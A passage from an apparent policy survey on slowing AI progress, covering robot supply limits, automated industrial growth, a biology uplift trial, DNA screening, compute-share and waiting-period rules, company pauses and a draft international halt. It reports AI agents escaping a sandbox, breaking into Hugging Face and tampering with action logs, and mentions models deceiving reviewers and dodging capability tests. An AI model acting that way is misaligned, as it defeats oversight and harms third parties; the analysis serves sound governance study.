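| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth in humanoids is the least informative of these figures. It started from almost nothing, and most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because companies use them for inspection and security.

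Most robot parts are plentiful. The main exception is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's speed into enough force to lift a limb. Manufacturers make about three million a year of one type used in load-bearing joints. The humanoid design that Denain and Rivière consider needs six of these, so current supply would cover 500,000 humanoids a year if all of them went into humanoids. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach that limit about two and a half years after 2025.

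A new factory also takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries, although a company can convert an American car plant in six to ten months. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became far more useful and demand soared at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million humanoids a year would add less than one robot annually for every hundred of those workers.

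These estimates assume that people run the factories. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots, because it would matter only after manufacturers had deployed many capable ones.

### Factories that build factories

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) tries to estimate how fast production could grow after that point. Today there is little use in building more factories than people can staff. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, much more of the output could go into expanding production.

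A simple model shows how the loop works. Suppose that an automated industry needs $k$ years of its own output to build a copy of itself, after replacing whatever wears out, and that it spends a share $s$ of its output on doing so. It then doubles in

$$\frac{k \ln 2}{s}\ \text{years}.$$

If $k$ is 1.2 and the industry reinvests everything, it doubles every ten months. If it reinvests half, it doubles every 20 months.

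Binder's own, much more detailed calculation uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of each industry's equipment and buildings. He finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

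Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

He assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, though he says current systems are not close to this. He also argues that any such system could operate a robot, because some remote jobs already require real-time control and physical prediction. This seems right under his definition. But AI systems might learn to do most research long before they can do every remote job, and software progress could then accelerate for years before the industrial loop began.

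Another objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people whose tasks were automated could move into the remaining jobs. This works less well if those jobs require rare skills rather than ones most people can learn.

The tables also can't show a shortage at a single company such as ASML, because they describe whole industries. Binder finds that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect the growth rate, but a part that is unavailable for three years is a different problem from an expensive one. Raw materials seem less of an obstacle because mining is only about 1% of output, although cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold.

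Governments could also forbid such an expansion. Binder thinks regulation would slow it but could hardly stop it, because any country that allowed it would become much richer, and a two-year lead would mean four times the production. His argument about incentives is strong, but new factories and power stations on this scale would be far easier to detect than a research project on eight chips, so governments that agreed on limits would have a better chance of enforcing them.

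### What AI can do without a body

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that provides the best evidence that AI is limited without a body. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had the use of an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. About half could use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Everyone worked on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

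Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single language model.

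The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and most of the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that many failed because of planning mistakes, rather than because written advice can't teach manual skill. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. Of the 60 people with language models who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their final attempt and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Nearly two-thirds of the failures in this group therefore involved a mistake that somebody could have corrected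 at a desk.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. That suggests newer models would help more, but researchers would have to repeat the trial to find out how much.

Language models already help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. But novices fail to use much of the models' knowledge. Novices with language models scored 28% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, while recent models working alone scored 55 to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Less of that knowledge would go unused if a model could direct a robotic laboratory itself.

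AI agents can cause some harms through software alone, without a laboratory or a robot. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of the agents had taken part.

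An AI system can also get people or companies to do physical work. In March 2026, Ginkgo opened a service that takes a plain-language description of an experiment, gives an immediate price and runs the experiment with robots. The service is for scientists, but an AI agent that can pay might also be able to place an order, unless the laboratory checks its customers' identities. Chan and colleagues worry that people with privileged access to advanced systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. An agent's ability to manage people and money over a long period is less certain, and Binder compares watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

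Lacking a body therefore seriously limits an AI when a task takes many skilled physical steps and nobody is willing to do them. It hardly limits an AI whose target is a computer, and in other cases the AI may be able to persuade or pay people to do the physical work.

### Screening synthetic DNA

A government can try to stop a dangerous plan when somebody needs physical materials to carry it out. Synthetic DNA is the most developed example. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes, 16 of which became viruses that killed bacteria. Somebody had to make the DNA before any of these designs could infect a cell.

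Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialised suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. But screening has largely been voluntary in the United States, and a company that skips the checks can win business from one that doesn't. Gammack, himself a supplier, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the government should regulate his industry.

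On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of the genetic sequence), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

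The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers can therefore continue without screening. Two bills in Congress could close this gap. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

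Dangerous orders can often get through even when most suppliers screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% screen and 90% of those would catch a dangerous order. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of success. Three independent attempts would raise that to 63% if nobody reported the refusals. This is why reporting matters, and why Monrad and colleagues want to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers are careless.

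Even universal screening would miss some dangerous orders. AI can redesign a sequence so that it doesn't resemble a known threat but keeps its harmful function, or help someone split an order into pieces that each look harmless. Better screening software and shared records could reduce both problems. Screening also doesn't stop someone from taking a pathogen from nature or a laboratory freezer.

### Laboratories, robots and human approval

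An automated laboratory that works for outside customers is in a similar position to a DNA supplier, since it knows who the customer is and what experiment they want. A government could require it to verify customers, keep records and have a biologist review risky requests before the robots start. These rules would make it harder for an AI agent or an unskilled person to buy laboratory work. They would not affect people who own their own equipment, and customers could split a project between several laboratories.

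Robots fit some of the criteria that Sastry and colleagues proposed for governable inputs fairly well. They are bulky, inspectors can count them, and owners can lock them up. A register of large fleets might therefore give a government early warning of an industrial expansion. Restricting the supply of robots would be harder than restricting the supply of chips. Reducers are the scarcest part, but their makers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. New suppliers could therefore enter the market much more easily than a rival to ASML could.

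A human approval rule would control the action itself by requiring a person to agree before an AI system runs a hazardous experiment or moves dangerous material. According to a Pistoia Alliance executive quoted by R&D World, drug companies already follow a similar rule for documents, where a person must check a model's work before it goes to a regulator.

Approving every action would often be impractical. In the Ginkgo project, a reviewer would have had to approve about 280 experiments every working day. People instead set limits in advance and let the system work within them. This is reasonable when the experiments involve a harmless protein, but it depends on somebody foreseeing which experiments could be dangerous. Approval can prevent an accident or stop a system that has exceeded its instructions, but it doesn't protect against a reviewer who wants to cause harm or a system that has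 deceived the reviewer about what the experiment is for.

These controls also have to work before a pathogen escapes. A shortage of reducers limits how many robots an attacker could build, but a virus makes its own copies. None of the physical controls would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Preventing it would have required better security on the computers where the agents were running.

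## Restricting what developers may do

A government that wants to slow the development of more capable AI agents can restrict what a developer does with its chips and staff without taking them away. Better security might have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, but it would not have slowed the work of making the next agents more capable. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

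A week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested four rules the United States could impose on its own companies. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) would begin with a pause on improving frontier models. They would then either divide up each company's compute or allow only older models to do AI research, and eventually cap the risk a company may create. They call these ideas tentative, but they think the government could impose a slowdown today with almost no preparation.

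### Dividing up a company's compute

The pause would apply to models that a company uses internally as well as those it sells. One way to enforce it is to require the company to use all its compute to run inference for outside customers. The company then has no chips for training, experiments or running its own AI researchers, but it can still earn money from its existing models.

This rule is fairly easy to audit, because any training run breaks it, whatever its purpose. An auditor could compare the records of what each cluster ran with customers' requests. It would be harder to tell whether a customer is independent, since a developer could rent its chips to a friendly start-up that does AI research. Researchers could also develop methods on a few chips elsewhere, and engineers could build better tools around an existing model. After the pause, the company would have a store of untested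 ideas and perhaps more chips, so it might quickly recover some of the lost time. Lifland and colleagues see the pause only as a stopgap until other measures let training resume.

One of those measures would set minimum shares for two uses of a company's compute. In the example given, at least 70% goes to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes. That leaves at most 5% for private work, including most of the work of building a better commercial model. Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about 74% of OpenAI's own compute spending in 2024, so a 5% cap would cut the private share about 15-fold.

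The rule limits training, experiments and in-house AI researchers all at once, so a company couldn't make up for lost experiments by running more AI researchers.

Outside auditors with extensive access would check the shares. They wouldn't have to decide whether a project is really about safety, because the company would have to publish all the code and outputs from that 25%, with limited exceptions. The company would have little reason to include its best ideas, since competitors could read them, and outsiders could spot a flagrant violation. But training on people's ratings, which made chatbots far more useful, grew partly out of safety research, and publication would give any similar advance to every competitor, including foreign ones.

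A fixed percentage of a company's chips also provides more computing power as the company adds chips. If a company tripled its stock every year, 5% of it would provide as much computing power after about two and a half years as 74% did at the start. Better methods would let that 5% achieve the same results even sooner. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities, for instance with the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private tests, and to adjust the minimum shares accordingly.

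### Making new models wait

The alternative is to let companies use a model to do AI research only some time after it finishes training, perhaps nine months. This restricts the AI part of the research workforce but not training or experiments.

How much this rule would slow progress depends on how easily research labour can replace experiments. Suppose a company's newest model would multiply its research labour by 12, and a nine-month-old model by only four. If the earlier formula gives compute and labour equal weights and experiment compute doesn't change, the rule cuts research output by 13% when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 55% when it is 2. Lifland and colleagues advise governments to choose between this rule and the minimum shares. As long as nobody knows the elasticity, the minimum shares look safer, because they restrict experiments as well as AI labour.

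However, a delay also gives people time to examine a new model before it can sabotage research or pass its own aims on to its successor.

To enforce the delay, an auditor would need to know when each model finished training and what employees asked it to do. The finish date is hard to establish because developers keep training their models, so a company could make many small updates and argue that none is a new model. Reviewing employees' requests is also hard because the auditor would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming. A company could comply and still advance by running more copies of an old model or, unless the rule counts it as research, by having a new model write training material.

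Dario Amodei wants a similar rule with a shorter wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. Progress had become much faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a misaligned swarm of agents might do if it were more capable. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to improve alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Calls in 2023 for a pause had made little sense to him because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these problems.

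*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally, submit to outside tests, and admit permanent evaluators. The other two principles are a waiting period and a power to block models that are too capable for their safeguards. Amodei rejects a complete halt because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

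During the waiting period, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Amodei, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), has in mind a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. The wait wouldn't by itself stop a company from selling the model.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI companies to stop altogether, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control, the company's rule would delay this by 84 days. The same calculation for the other proposals gives much longer delays.

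| Wait after each new model | Delay over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 12 to 18 months |
| 9 months | 4.5 years |

These delays are upper limits because they assume no progress during the wait, whereas people and older models would continue the research. So Amodei's proposed law could provide the year or two he wants only under very favourable assumptions, or if the agency lengthened the wait.

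Other critics agree that the wait is too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, who said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, which surpasses human intellectual abilities, and would pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist.

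Amodei replies that even a limited delay stops developers from immediately using a new model to build the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Fourteen days will hardly slow the company, but the experiment could show whether it can separate AI research from its staff's other uses of a model, which a longer delay required by law would depend on.

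### Limits on capability and risk

Under Amodei's fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures that each one requires. It could block the training or use of a model that crosses a threshold without those measures in place. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that he prefers this approach to compute caps, and that the agency could act without waiting for imminent danger.

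According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic had already proposed in June that regulation eventually move from compute thresholds to capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less and less compute. A capability threshold also fits Amodei's aim of letting safeguards catch up, because a company that improves its safeguards can continue, whereas a compute cap holds back all companies equally, however careful they are.

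But a capability threshold doesn't limit any particular input, so an auditor can't check it by counting chips. The auditor has to either test the model after much of its training is done or rely on a forecast. A company could also stop just short of the threshold, then make the model more useful by adding tools or letting it compute for longer.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would also have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series.

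Altman and Brockman would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity has the advantage of improving smoothly, whereas a model can reach the top score on an ordinary test.

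OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose essay of 22 November preceded the proposal, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays his remarks from TechCrunch, adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Missing the reasoning gains is a serious fault in a legal trigger, because a developer could repeat the post-training gains behind GPT-5 without lowering its model's perplexity. The proposal's other tests would have to detect those gains.

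For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to prove that they can monitor their models. Researchers now do this partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out, but Brockman says this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI's safety requirement is more specific than Amodei's, but Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce it. Amodei wants an agency with the power to block a model.

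The AI Futures Project's fourth rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and the government might require the company to keep that risk below 1% a month. The company could choose how to stay under the limit, and might even accept a method that is ten times less efficient if it were safer. The other three rules give companies no incentive to trade efficiency for safety in this way.

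The example ceiling is surprisingly high. A risk of 1% a month adds up to

$$1-0.99^{12} \approx 11\%$$

over a year. Five companies at the limit, with independent risks, would create a combined risk of about 45% a year. A government could choose a much lower number, but nobody has a reliable way to measure any of them, and a company could comply by finding an optimistic assessor. Lifland and colleagues consider the ceiling the best rule in principle, though they admit that it is subjective and more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

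Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, make a related objection to Amodei's plan. According to Common Dreams, they argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do, so companies could carry on dangerously with official approval. This objection also applies to their own organisation's risk ceiling, but much less to minimum shares of compute, which an auditor can check without knowing how dangerous a model is.

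### What companies stopped in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused training one of the models involved, Inc. Russia reports. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

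The September pause was broader. After an agent in training gained access to a public chatbot, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, such as programs or web browsers, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, but they didn't say how long it lasted. Much other work continued. Brockman said the company paused only a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face attack.

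Anthropic postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that it may extend. Amodei says no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic also held back one frontier model from full internal use and paused the general release of new ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the release pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will join them. Anthropic says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

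These measures restrict different things. A company that pauses a release loses sales but can keep using the model for research. Delaying pre-training postpones the next large model, but researchers can still run experiments and train existing models further. OpenAI's September pause probably slowed research the most while it lasted, because it covered the training of the best models and much of their use in research.

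Amodei called the six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all cooperated. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, examined how developers could stop together if one discovered dangerous capabilities in a model.

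A voluntary agreement between the leading companies could look like collusion. Altman said in July that the hard part was finding a mechanism that avoided this without using regulation to shut out competitors. A law would remove the appearance of collusion, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than agreeing among themselves to produce less.

### Which developers a rule should cover

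A government also has to decide who must obey these rules. It could base this on the compute used to train a model, what the model can do, or the size of the company.

| Trigger | Can officials apply it before training? | How a developer might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from an estimate | Use distillation, or spend more on experiments and inference |
| Capability | Only from a forecast | Do badly on the tests, or add tools afterwards |
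| Company size | Yes, from its accounts | Move the work to a partner or a new company |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) favours rules for large companies. A modern AI system may combine several models with other software, and much of its ability can come from that software or from the compute used to run the system. A rule about one model's training therefore misses these sources of ability and soon becomes outdated. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole companies, partly because their products change quickly.

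This argument is especially strong for rules about what happens inside a developer. Minimum shares of compute make sense only for a company, since a single model has no compute budget to divide. A waiting period applies between one model and the next, so the regulator needs to see all of a company's research. The weakness is that such rules could miss a small developer that reaches the frontier cheaply. For example, a rule based on revenue would probably have missed David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, despite its huge first funding round.

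Anthropic's June proposal would cover developers that train a model above the European compute threshold and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A critic quoted by Hot Air complains that Anthropic's draft legislation uses the same compute figure, about 1% of what he says frontier models now need, and would therefore cover many smaller developers. If the draft also includes the financial test, most of them would be exempt, and the compute figure would mainly exclude large companies that don't build general-purpose models. A capability trigger could also cover small developers with unusually strong models.

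### Evaluators and the influence of incumbents

Almost all of these rules depend on having somebody inside the company. In September, Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the officials whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI followed.

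The six-week delay shows why such access matters. One critic suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't tell whether that was true, but an evaluator who had seen the original plans and the reasons for changing them could. According to thezvi, the companies have held back some of the promised access, partly to protect intellectual property. thezvi also doubts that audits will have consequences or that a law could keep companies from gaming their risk reports.

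Other critics worry about who would do the regulating. Hot Air alleges that the organisations qualified to inspect frontier companies have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Freedom Bunker reports objections from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down, and he expects established companies with large legal departments to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

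Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says that Anthropic's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of catastrophe. Amodei now says he will make a stronger law one of his top priorities. He also wants states to remain free to adopt stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause even when they comply with the law.

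Bullock's evidence is better than the evidence about personal ties, because anyone can compare a bill with an essay. He proposes an easy test, which is to write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. Having the evaluators work for the government, as Amodei allows, would make them less dependent on the industry, though the government would have to pay enough to hire people who understand the work.

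The waiting period temporarily deprives the leaders of their best research tool and doesn't apply to smaller developers, so it doesn't obviously favour the leaders. Compliance costs are a better reason to worry about newcomers, especially when a growing company first crosses the threshold.

### Whether slower American companies help China

An American law would bind only American companies. Hot Air reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed GPT-6 Astra by 0.6 points on one index in November. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that whoever wins AI wins.

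Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much of their progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured.

Suppose that Chinese developers are four months behind and a law halves the pace of American progress. If they continued at the old American pace, they would catch up in eight months. If half of their progress came from American work and slowed with it, they would need 16 months. If they could only copy, they would never catch up. The reply therefore seems right about the direction of the effect, but the United States could slow down for years and keep its lead only if copying accounted for most Chinese progress. A slowdown of several months is much easier to defend.

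If a company can sell a new model immediately but must wait 90 days to use it for AI research, a Chinese developer with a fraudulent account could start using it for research first. To prevent this, the company would have to detect such customers or delay the sale. Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research would also help Chinese developers, because the published research would be as useful to them as to anyone else.

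Amodei wants to protect the American lead by other means. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and better protect model weights, secret methods and model outputs. These measures could make a slowdown safer for the United States, but he also wants China to cooperate on AI safety. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has already described his September plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from AI governance.

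## International halts that restrict several inputs at once

The commentary *America First* discusses whether the United States could slow down without China's agreement, on the premise that no other country can produce a frontier model. The United States could probably do so for a few months without losing its lead, since recent estimates put the best Chinese models roughly three to seven months behind. A halt lasting years would need China's participation, and eventually that of every other country that could catch up.

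Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for such a halt for MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which may take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think developers are not on course to solve alignment in time, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping.

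### Limits in the draft agreement

The draft sets these limits on training, which its drafters describe as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing model, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |

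The upper limit is about three times the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and a tenth of the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, exceeded it, using about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, and because better methods will let training runs of this size produce more capable models by the time an agreement takes effect. People could still use existing models, and officials could exempt safe projects such as self-driving cars.

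Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored data centre within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so the largest unmonitored cluster would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2\ \text{years}$$

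to reach the upper limit. It would reach the lower one in a week.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factories that make the processors and memory to the data centres that install them. Factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The agreement's governing council could cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips and race ahead after leaving. Normally, only members could buy chips from other members, which would give countries a reason to join.

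The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help people spread training over unmonitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Research on particular uses, including drug discovery and robots for specific tasks, would remain legal. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list.

Enforcement starts with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a data centre by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb it, whether or not the offending country had joined. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent.

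The United States and China would initially be the council's only members, and each would have a veto. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. It could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. Each would still have its own intelligence services and access to the other's declared sites, but if it suspected a violation at an undeclared site, it might have no remedy except pressure or force.

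### Why the draft limits both chips and research

AI improves through both computing power and better methods, so Scher and colleagues expect a limit on one to leave progress open through the other. If efficiency triples every year, governments that want to keep the same protection would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to a single one within

$$\frac{\ln 16}{\ln 3} \approx 2.5\ \text{years},$$

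and eventually monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They worry even more about sudden jumps. One estimate they cite credits the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold saving, about two years of ordinary progress. The chip limit wouldn't prevent such discoveries, since about half of the innovations Barnett catalogued needed no more than eight H100s.

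A research ban alone would let developers apply today's methods at ever larger scale. It would also be harder to enforce without chip controls, which stop a secret group from using a new method on a large cluster unobserved.

The draft lets people run existing models with few restrictions, on the judgement that the models of August 2025 could do little to bring superintelligence closer. Anthropic says AI systems have since taken over part of its research and development, so an agreement signed now would probably also have to control what people use existing models for.

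### A moratorium on new chips

Four months before the draft, three of its four authors, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), had described a simpler plan in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They suggested that governments could stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. They wrote that limits on existing chips and on research would help, but might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades.

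This plan assumes that nobody has yet built enough chips to produce dangerous AI, that near-term progress depends on adding more chips, and that governments act early. The later draft assumes, more cautiously, that the amount of compute dangerous AI requires is unknown and that better methods will keep reducing it unless governments restrict research.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference matters. Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI compute would grow a hundredfold by 2030. Suppose that dangerous AI needs all of that growth and governments freeze the stock of chips at its 2025 level. If efficiency triples every year, better methods make up for the missing chips in

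$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2\ \text{years}.$$

If methods improve by 50% a year, the slower rate that one estimate gives for small training runs, this takes 11 years. For the delay to last 20 years, methods can improve by no more than 26% a year.

Such slow progress is conceivable if most past efficiency gains depended on growing scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the years up to 2023. Chips would also wear out. But AI systems that do research could speed up progress, and the stock of chips has grown a great deal since 2025. A moratorium without research limits could plausibly gain several years, but the claim about decades looks optimistic.

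The main advantage of a moratorium on making advanced chips is that rivals would only have to check that factories had stopped production. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to verifying that a factory is shut, but they say tracking chips with built-in hardware still lacks working prototypes. One country might even impose the moratorium alone as a last resort. Scher and colleagues prefer to let monitored production continue, because people could use the new chips to run existing models.

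### How the controls depend on each other

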